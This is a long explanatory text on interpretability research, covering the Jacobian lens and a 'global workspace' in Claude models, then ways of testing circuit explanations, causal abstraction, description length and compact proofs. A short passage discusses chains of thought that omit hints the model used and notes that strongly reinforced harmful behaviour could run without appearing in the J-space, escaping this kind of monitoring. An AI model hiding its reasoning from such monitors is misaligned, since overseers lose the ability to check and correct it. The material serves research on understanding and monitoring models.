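If a chain of thought can leave things out, it would help to know what the model could have written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters the stream at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J* for each layer. If *h* is the residual stream at that layer and *W* stands for the model's output weights, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

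scores = *W* *J* *h*

gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly *h* disposes the model to write it, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so a high score means that the model could typically put the concept into words, even if it isn't about to.

Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. Typically about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once in the middle layers, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. This part of the activations is called the J-space.

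In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The token "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps made the expected answer the most likely one in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

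The J-lens is designed to find directions that affect words, so we should expect those directions to affect what a model reports. Their role in unwritten reasoning is less obvious. To test it, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a larger remainder. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, the 28% fell to 6%, which is strong evidence that most of the effect passes through the J-space.

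The J-lens also shows short calculations within a single pass. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the scores for 21, 42 and 49 peaked at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, in the order the calculation requires. In a chain of thought, the model would have written down 21 and 42 before giving the answer.

Much of a model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish direction with the French one while the model read the question.

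| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for all eight passages tested. The token "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about as often in every kind of task, including the two that the swap didn't affect. In another experiment, the model wrapped lines of text at the right width although no number appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked the model for the width, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer but not where it broke the line.

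Next, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. The strongest version reduced accuracy on questions like the spider one to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. On school mathematics problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have held in the J-space. Writing out steps also gives a model more chances to recover from a mistake, which could explain part of the difference.

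Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes the term "global workspace" from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when many separate processes in the brain can use it. The paper contrasts thoughts that people can describe with the unnoticed processing that controls their posture and breathing. It compares the J-space to the brain's workspace only in function and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

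The experiments suggest two reasons why a chain of thought might omit a hint. The model may have held the hint in a form it could report, as it held "spider", but not written it down. Or the hint may have acted through processing that the model doesn't report from, as the line width did. Researchers could distinguish these by swapping the hint in the J-space when the model doesn't mention it. If the answer changes to match the swapped-in hint, the model was using the hint in a form it could have reported.

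A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its output makes no sense to the researchers. They also can't predict which tasks need the J-space, and in practice they call the tasks that don't automatic. Harmful behaviour could also become automatic if training reinforces it strongly enough, so they don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

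## How can an explanation be tested against the network?

When Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, they tested one step of one calculation. An explanation of a whole behaviour involves broader claims: that certain parts of the network produce the behaviour, that each part has a particular role, and that the remaining parts don't matter. Researchers have devised tests for all of these claims, but a wrong explanation can pass any of these tests.

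### What a circuit keeps

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should write "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. The proposed algorithm finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and writes the one that remains. The paper assigns these steps to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

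The researchers scored the model by the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged over many sentences. The whole model scored 3.56. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. With only the circuit intact, the model scored 3.10.

Faithfulness puts such a result on a common scale:

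faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

Wang and colleagues reported only the difference between the two scores, 0.46, so we have to assume a score for the fully ablated model. If ablating everything removes all information about the names, the model favours neither name, so its score is 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 3.10/3.56 = 0.87. If the ablated model still favoured the right name by 1, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 2.10/2.56 = 0.82. Faithfulness therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

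A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested a circuit that an automatic method had found in GPT-2 using sentences about two people. The circuit scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

Averages can hide large errors. If the model scores 4 on one sentence and 2 on another, while the circuit scores 2 and 4, both average 3. The faithfulness is then a perfect 1, although the circuit is wrong about both sentences. Errors on rare cases are even easier to miss. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, only 100 add a number to itself. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to such pairs, but an explanation of addition that left out these neurons could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing the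 circuit with the model on each problem and reporting the groups of problems on which they differ most.

### Parts that cover for one another

Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 and expected the model to fail. The score fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, began to copy the name. The researchers suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backups.

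A circuit can be faithful without these backup heads. A smaller circuit that left them out came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the fuller circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore added two requirements. Completeness means that the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. For every set *K* of the circuit's parts, this difference should be small:

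| score of circuit without *K* − score of model without *K* |

Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each part, there must be some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter.

The rule machine for adding numbers shows why both are needed. Suppose someone explains it with the last-digit rule and the rough-size rule but overlooks the parity rule.

| Removed from both | Explanation with two rules | Whole machine |
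|---|---|---|
| Nothing | right answer | right answer |
| Rough-size rule | 19 or 20 answers tie | 19 or 20 answers tie |
| Last-digit rule | nine answers tie | four or five answers tie |

The explanation is perfectly faithful because it gets every sum right. Only the last row reveals the missing rule. Once added to the explanation, the parity rule also passes the minimality test. Removing it alone changes nothing, but removing it after the last-digit rule increases the number of tied answers from four or five to nine.

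In a bag of heuristics, many rules support the same answer, so removing them one at a time may have almost no effect. Researchers have to remove groups, but there are often too many to test them all. The best-known circuit in a language model has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to the removed set one at a time. This produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Most of the sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

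### Swapping everything that shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by swapping whatever the explanation implies is interchangeable. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks it answers "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. In the researcher's explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant.

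If this is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works back from the output and makes all such replacements at once, choosing the substitute inputs at random. It then measures the network's loss. A large rise in loss means some replacement destroyed information that the explanation treated as irrelevant.

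Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's value with one from another real input, rather than with zero or an average. The researcher wants to know whether the part carries information relevant to the task, not whether the network could run without it. A value from another input is still typical for that part, so the replacement removes only the connection to the current input.

Redwood Research, for example, studied a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. They hypothesised that one attention head checks whether a closing bracket ever comes too early. The test replaces the head's output on one string with its output on another string for which that check has the same result.

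Vague explanations pass scrubbing easily. For example, the hypothesis that the last part of an adding machine holds the sum permits only replacements from problems with the same sum, such as 70 + 4 for 48 + 26, so the table machine, the rule machine and the column machine would all pass perfectly. Telling them apart requires a more specific hypothesis, such as that a certain part holds the carry. Redwood Research suggests starting with broad claims and making them more specific while watching the loss. It also acknowledges that scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, because it checks only which inputs are equivalent for a part. Scrubbing also compares averages, as faithfulness does, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

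### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In a psychology task that suits this approach, a child or animal sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are related in the same way. The answer is yes if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has three variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, *B*₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and *C* is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

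An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one problem but gives one variable the value it has on another.

| Problem | First pair | Second pair | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | square, square | smile, frown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | square, diamond | smile, smile | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First, with *B*₁ from the second | square, square | smile, frown | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer to both problems is no, but the algorithm predicts yes after the swap. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network by replacing the activations that supposedly carry *B*₁. A network that copied the answer from either problem would get this wrong. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

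Causal abstraction is the general form of this match. Suppose we change the network, run it, and translate its final state into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by translating the change first and then running the algorithm. Geiger (2025) treats activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis as versions of this comparison.

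*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for the picture task in which two neurons together carry *B*₁. One outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂ when that is positive, and the other does the same for *x*₂ − *x*₁, so their outputs are equal only when the two inputs match. In a trained network, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the variables until they rotated the space of activations, which let them look along directions that combine many neurons. Feucht and colleagues used the same technique, distributed alignment search, to find where Llama represents the starting month.

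The researcher has to think of the right algorithm before testing for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong candidates can miss structure in the network.

### An algorithm for every network

The result of an interchange test depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into variables. Suppose a researcher claims that the table machine, whose only internal state is the entry it has found, adds column by column. The researcher could label the entry for 48 + 26 "tens digits 4 and 2, units digit 4, carry 1". Column addition without the carry would give 64, so to "remove the carry" the researcher would move the machine to an entry whose answer is 64, such as 40 + 24. With a complicated enough set of labels, every swap would give the answer that column addition predicts, and the table would pass the test perfectly because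 the researcher's translation did the addition.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that for every possible answer, each layer has an activation that can produce it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is true of text.

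The result follows from the assumptions. No two inputs produce the same activation, so a translation can recover the input from the activation and compute any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, there is always an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so the translation can choose it.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations on real networks. In a version of the picture task that used numbers instead of pictures, a flexible translation reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. They also tried GPT-2's sentence-completion task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. The algorithm chose the answer based on which of two orders the names came in. It matched randomly initialised models almost perfectly, even though these models cannot do the task.

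Training doesn't always find the translation that the theorem guarantees. For an algorithm that copied the first input and then computed the answer in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of translation. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their translator.

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate the activations but not calculate with them. This prevents the trick with the table machine. Suppose each of its 10,000 entries has its own neuron, which is 1 when the machine uses that entry and 0 otherwise. A researcher might look for the carry along a direction that weights every neuron equally in size, with a positive sign for sums that carry and a negative sign for the rest. Swapping the carry along this direction would change each neuron by only 0.0002, and the machine would still print 74.

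The linear results in the Pythia models were also more sensible, because the match with the algorithm roughly followed the model's ability to do the task as training progressed and became almost perfect only at the end. But a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have solved part of the task itself. A linear test can also miss a variable that a network stores in another form. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction, although they know of no such variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues favour the linear account of their results but admit they can't justify this preference formally.

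The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem. They argued that if a physical system counts as performing a computation whenever some mapping exists from its states to the computation's states, then the claim that it performs the computation is trivial.

### Explanations that reach new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They would still say that a network implements an algorithm under a complicated translation, because the translation lets a researcher control the network, but they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. Researchers usually see only a small sample of what a network does, and they want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training. For example, a child who solves the picture task by comparing pairs should also manage pairs of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the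 child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

A lookup table that agrees with an algorithm is a good test of this reply. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the answer to the picture task in one step from four yes-or-no inputs. That step could be a table with 16 lines. One part of the circuit compares the first pair, but no part compares the second. The circuit can still be translated into the three-variable algorithm by defining *B*₂ as 1 whenever *B*₁ equals the circuit's output.

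The changes that this translation requires are a warning sign. To set *B*₁ to 1, a researcher has to fix one part's value and also replace the 16-line table with a new part that compares only the second pair, a comparison that the original circuit lacks.

The network and the table respond differently to new inputs. If 2 stands for an up arrow and 3 for a down arrow, the hand-built network's comparing neurons still work, since 2 − 2 is 0 and 3 − 2 is not. The table has no line for either number. The explanation "it compares the pairs" therefore correctly predicts how the network responds to a pair of arrows but not how the table does, as Geiger and colleagues' account requires.

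The reply is weaker when a table covers every case anyone will ask about. For sums below 100, researchers can't use a perfect score to tell the table machine from the column machine. If they can't test longer sums, they have to compare how the parts respond to swaps, with a limit on the translation, or compare the lengths of the two explanations.

Testing on unseen examples of the same kind isn't enough either, because a flexible translation can learn the algorithm from its training examples. Sutter and colleagues' translations worked on unseen test examples, but in the sentence task they failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A useful test changes something that the algorithm should ignore, such as the names.

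Wang and colleagues tested their explanation of GPT-2 by using it to predict when the model would make errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. They wrote passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in a separate sentence, and then have John give a bottle of milk to someone whom the model must name. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences and 0.4% of control passages that repeated John an extra time instead. The explanation predicted both results, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these passages without it.

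Evidence from other studies is mixed. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which finding an algorithm's variables inside a model, using only linear translations, helped predict whether the model would succeed on altered versions of a task. *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of unexpected behaviour by editing prompts and checking whether the behaviour changed. AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This is evidence that the tools don't help with such predictions, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms they find are wrong, since the transcript may already contain most of the clues.

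### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Many explanations of a network may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one bit is 1 and that the bits are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second bit is 1.

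The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the test data when they deleted the rest of the network. On average, there were 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons with logical steps that fitted the activations, which makes 45,543 labelled circuits in total. They also did the reverse, searching the network for places that matched either of two algorithms for XOR. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

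Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one labelled circuit. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations.

XOR has only four inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than the modular addition network, where an explanation has to account for 12,769 problems. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers, but those layers again had only three neurons each. Their counts therefore can't be applied to language models. Some of the explanations also differ only in where they locate the same algorithm, and a network may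 contain several copies of it. The experiment does show that passing the tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique.

In their networks, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow the options to one. They also ask whether there has to be only one, since an engineer might be satisfied with any explanation that lets them predict or control the network. This is reasonable for the cases the engineer has tested, but two explanations that agree on those cases may disagree on others, where at most one can be right.

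Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original or of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the networks share a method, variants should be closer to their own originals only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0.

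To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that test whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each program, so they knew in advance which program each network ran. Pairs of networks running the same program scored high. Pairs running different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and a sorting network compared with a duplicate-finding one scored 0.01. On GPT-2's sentence task, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

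If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the result to a large one. But they need to know which parts of a network are irrelevant before they can make variants of it. Variants based on a circuit that misses backup heads would be misleading, so the method depends on the circuit being faithful and complete.

### What a series of tests should establish

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their tests support. It compares the field with neuroscience, where researchers made similar mistakes about brain cells that respond to faces. The paper proposes separating several questions, which the table applies to a hypothetical network that may add numbers column by column.

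| Question | Possible test | Still open after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network represent the carry? | Train a probe to read it | Whether anything uses it |
| Does the network use it? | Swap it between problems | What the part that holds it does |
| What is that part's role? | Remove it and check that the answers are ten too small exactly where a carry is due | What it depends on |
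| How do the parts depend on one another? | Change the units digits and check that the carry changes, and then the tens digit | Whether this holds elsewhere |
| What stays the same? | Repeat with longer numbers and other trained networks | Cases nobody has tried |

Before any of this, researchers choose what to study, such as neurons, directions or circuits. Hu and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis too, and later results may overturn it. Every answer also depends on the measurement. For example, faithfulness depends on the ablation method.

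Examples from neuroscience show why the questions need separate tests. Scientists can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. When scientists briefly silenced one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffered at once, but birds that had permanently lost the region recovered their song. Part of the immediate effect came from disrupting other regions, so it did not reveal the silenced region's own role. The backup heads in GPT-2 cause the opposite problem, because they compensate when an important part is removed, so the removal has too little effect.

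Experiments on mice show how to find dependencies between parts. Before a delayed movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of the brain become active in a pattern that predicts the movement. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one side at a time would have suggested that neither was necessary, which is the mistake the completeness test is designed to catch.

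Hu and colleagues argue for the proposal from past cases and ran no experiment to check whether researchers who follow it find better explanations. The proposal does separate strong results from weaker ones among the studies of arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition has evidence on every question, including evidence of the same procedure in four other networks. The account of Llama's 28 neurons doesn't yet explain exactly how they compute the sum or show whether other models use the same method.

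## Must a good explanation be shorter than the network it explains?

A complete copy of a network's weights would pass every causal test, because it gives the same answers as the network and responds the same way to every swap and ablation. But it would not be an explanation, because it is as hard to understand as the network. An explanation has to leave something out. Simon and colleagues make this point about theories of deep learning by comparing them to maps, since a map at full resolution would be as big as the world. How much an explanation can leave out depends on what it explains, and some things may have no short explanation.

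### Marr's two types of theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the solution of a problem into a theory of what a system has to compute and why, and an algorithm for computing it. The Fourier transform has one theory but several algorithms, including a fast step-by-step method and a parallel one that uses optics. Marr called a theory of this kind, separate from any algorithm, a Type 1 theory.

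Not every problem has to have a simple theory. Sometimes many processes act at once, and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr calls this a Type 2 theory. His example is a protein, a long chain that folds into shape as its parts push and pull on one another. Only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to ignore some interactions, and if most of them are crucial at some stage, the theory will fail. When Marr was writing, the most promising studies simulated the chain in detail until its shape settled.

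Neural networks can now predict how proteins fold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this among the abilities that nobody knows how to program by hand. A trained network can therefore solve a problem for which people have no compact theory, though such a theory may still exist.

Marr similarly warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there is none, because the key decisions in a large working program may be hidden among many small ones that its designers made just to get it running. In research on addition in Llama, Nikankin and colleagues first described rules of thumb, and Feucht and colleagues later gave a simpler account of 28 neurons in terms of circles.

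The opposite mistake is to trust a neat theory because it usually predicts well. The vision researcher Julesz proposed that people tell textures apart by simple statistics of their brightness, but he also found textures with different statistics that people could not tell apart. Marr preferred a messier account with several processes, although he admitted that it was less attractive.

He also wrote that the two types are the ends of a spectrum, with other problems in between. A theory of electrical forces can usually leave out gravity, because the two act independently under normal conditions. In protein folding, several influences act at once and matter about equally.

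Marr's types classify problems, while interpretability researchers study the networks that solve them. Addition has a Type 1 theory, but a network could add using a collection of rules that has no shorter description. A short rule for the answers therefore doesn't guarantee a short explanation of how the network computes them.

### Measuring length in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it exactly. A table of all sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. In a common programming language, the rule is `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters at 8 bits each, or 72 bits. This doesn't count the bits needed to define the language, including addition and remainders. Description lengths differ between languages, but the difference can't exceed the length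 of a fixed program that translates between them.

Now suppose someone fills a table of the same size with random numbers. There are about 2^87,087 possible tables but far fewer short descriptions, and each description can pick out only one table. So at most about one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list of its entries. A network that stores a typical random table therefore has no rule for researchers to find, which agrees with the Google DeepMind team's argument about pure memorisation.

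We can prove that a table has a short description by finding one, but no general procedure can show that a particular table has none. This gives a mathematical reason for Marr's warning too.

On a small task, a description can easily be shorter than the network without explaining how it works. The output matrix of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network has 57,856 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 1.85 million bits, more than twenty times as many as a table of the network's answers. A useful explanation of this network should therefore be shorter than the table as well. For a language model, a table of answers to all possible prompts would be much longer than the weights, so the explanation's length should be compared with that of the weights.

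The one-line rule is shorter than both the table and the network, but it describes only the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that give the same outputs as a network from those whose steps also match its internal states, layer by layer. An account of the rotation method must include the formula for adding angles and the frequencies the network uses. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, so naming the five takes only about 22 more bits. This longer account predicts what happens when a researcher removes some of the frequencies.

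A short description can also be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. The length of an explanation depends on how exact it has to be. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that it is only possible to interpret a network at a given scale of precision. A description that reproduced every digit of a network's logits would have to include all of the network's noise.

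### When a program has a succinct algorithm

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines when an algorithm is short enough to be informative. He treats an algorithm as a finite diagram whose arrows are labelled with the names of operations, such as "take the remainder". A program implements the algorithm if replacing each name with code that performs the operation produces the program.

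One program can implement several algorithms. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly divides one by the other and keeps the remainder. A program that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction implements both this algorithm and a more detailed one that includes the subtraction steps. A program that finds remainders another way implements only the first of these.

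On this definition, a neural network could count as its own algorithm, with its matrices as the operations. Seiller argues that we would learn almost nothing from such an algorithm, so he adds a condition on length. The condition uses a function *f* that grows more slowly than the program's size *n*, meaning that *f*(*n*)/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows. A program has an *f*-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm no larger than *f*(*n*). If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, for example, a program of a million symbols must implement an algorithm of at most a thousand symbols to qualify.

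Seiller then concludes that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm falls to zero as programs get larger because, as with random tables, there are too few short algorithms for all the long programs. This argument works only if the operations are fixed in advance. Otherwise, a single arrow labelled "give the answer" would describe every program, with the whole program as its one operation. Seiller's argument prevents this by assuming a fixed procedure for turning an algorithm into a program, but his formal definition doesn't include that condition. Causal tests have a similar loophole when researchers allow unlimited translations.

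With the operations fixed, the definition separates the main cases as follows.

| Case | Short rule for the answers | Short account of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Random table | None | None |
| Table of sums modulo 113 | One line | None, because it only retrieves entries |
| Modular addition network | One line | Rotation at a few frequencies, with small errors |
| Othello-GPT | The rules of the game | Only in part, since hundreds of neurons each detect their own patterns |
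| Pythia's sports facts | None, apart from hints in the names | None found for the lookup itself |

The explanation of the modular addition network also gets shorter relative to the network as the modulus grows. The embedding needs a row for every number, but by McCracken and colleagues' result, the network needs only a few more frequencies.

### Explanations as shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead measure the length of a proof that the network is accurate, and judge an explanation by how much it shortens that proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, points out that this measure can be used to grade an explanation of a network's mechanism no matter how researchers found it.

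Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random starting weights, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly. Each had a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Adding one to a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4 relative to the others, so 40 gets about twelve times as much attention as 38.

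A proof here is a calculation on the weights that gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, together with an argument that the bound is valid. A wrong explanation can make the bound uselessly low, but the bound still holds. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic steps in the calculation. The longest proof runs the network on every input and gives its exact accuracy, while an empty proof guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero. A good explanation should allow a proof to guarantee high accuracy in few steps.

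The first shortcut uses the network's design. The researchers proved that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on every such sequence built from a longer list's numbers, it is right on that list too. Further shortcuts use what the researchers learned about the weights, for example that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

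| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the weights to avoid checking every set of three | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof, and shorter ones generally guaranteed less. They also counted the free values each proof left unexplained, which a person would have to read off from the network. The first proof in the table left about a billion, the second 16,000 and the third 8,000. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were higher for networks whose attention fitted the explanation more closely. This trend accounted for 41% of the variation where it was clearest.

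The results favour detailed explanations less than one might expect. The second proof uses little knowledge of the weights, yet it takes four million times fewer steps than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The proof based on the more detailed explanation was another sixteen times shorter but lost 25 points.

The main obstacle is the small, irregular values in the weights that the explanation doesn't account for. Without information about how these errors combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case. If there are 100 errors, each either +1 or −1 with unrelated signs, they typically add up to about 10 in either direction, but the proof has to allow for 100.

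The problem gets worse when matrices multiply one another. When Gross and colleagues simplified the three matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple algorithm without there being any short proof that it does. But a better explanation can sometimes make such errors easier to bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Yip and colleagues, who found that the neurons in modular addition networks approximate an integral and used this to calculate a limit on the error quickly.

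### A dispute about shuffling

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. These networks learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Another task in the family uses the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The network takes two shuffles as input and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

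Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. Because the matrices in modular addition are rotations, this account extends the clock algorithm to other groups. Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that it works by elimination. For example, a neuron might be nearly inactive when the combined shuffle sends the second object to fourth place, and otherwise raise the scores of answers that don't send it there.

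Wu and colleagues found that both accounts correctly describe properties of single neurons, but neither fully explains how the neurons work together. The first leaves out how they multiply matrices. The second fits many sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

Their own explanation is easiest to picture with four objects. If the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered 1 to 4, every shuffle of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners in the same way. Wu and colleagues found such a tetrahedron in the weights of a trained network. For five objects, the equivalent shape has five corners in four dimensions. The network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners, including each corner paired with itself. Together, these neurons give each candidate answer a score that depends only on how that candidate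 differs from the right answer.

This also explained why networks in the earlier work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable shape has five corners and needs 25 neurons for the first kind, but ten corners and 100 neurons for the second.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs. A program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others. It then calculates how much smaller, at most, this lead could be in the real network. If the lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. In the new explanation, the idealised network treats every problem alike, so the program needs to run it only once.

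The researchers tried this on 100 networks trained to shuffle five objects. Running all 14,400 problems took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, while the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The new proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. The proof based on elimination gave no guarantee for any network.

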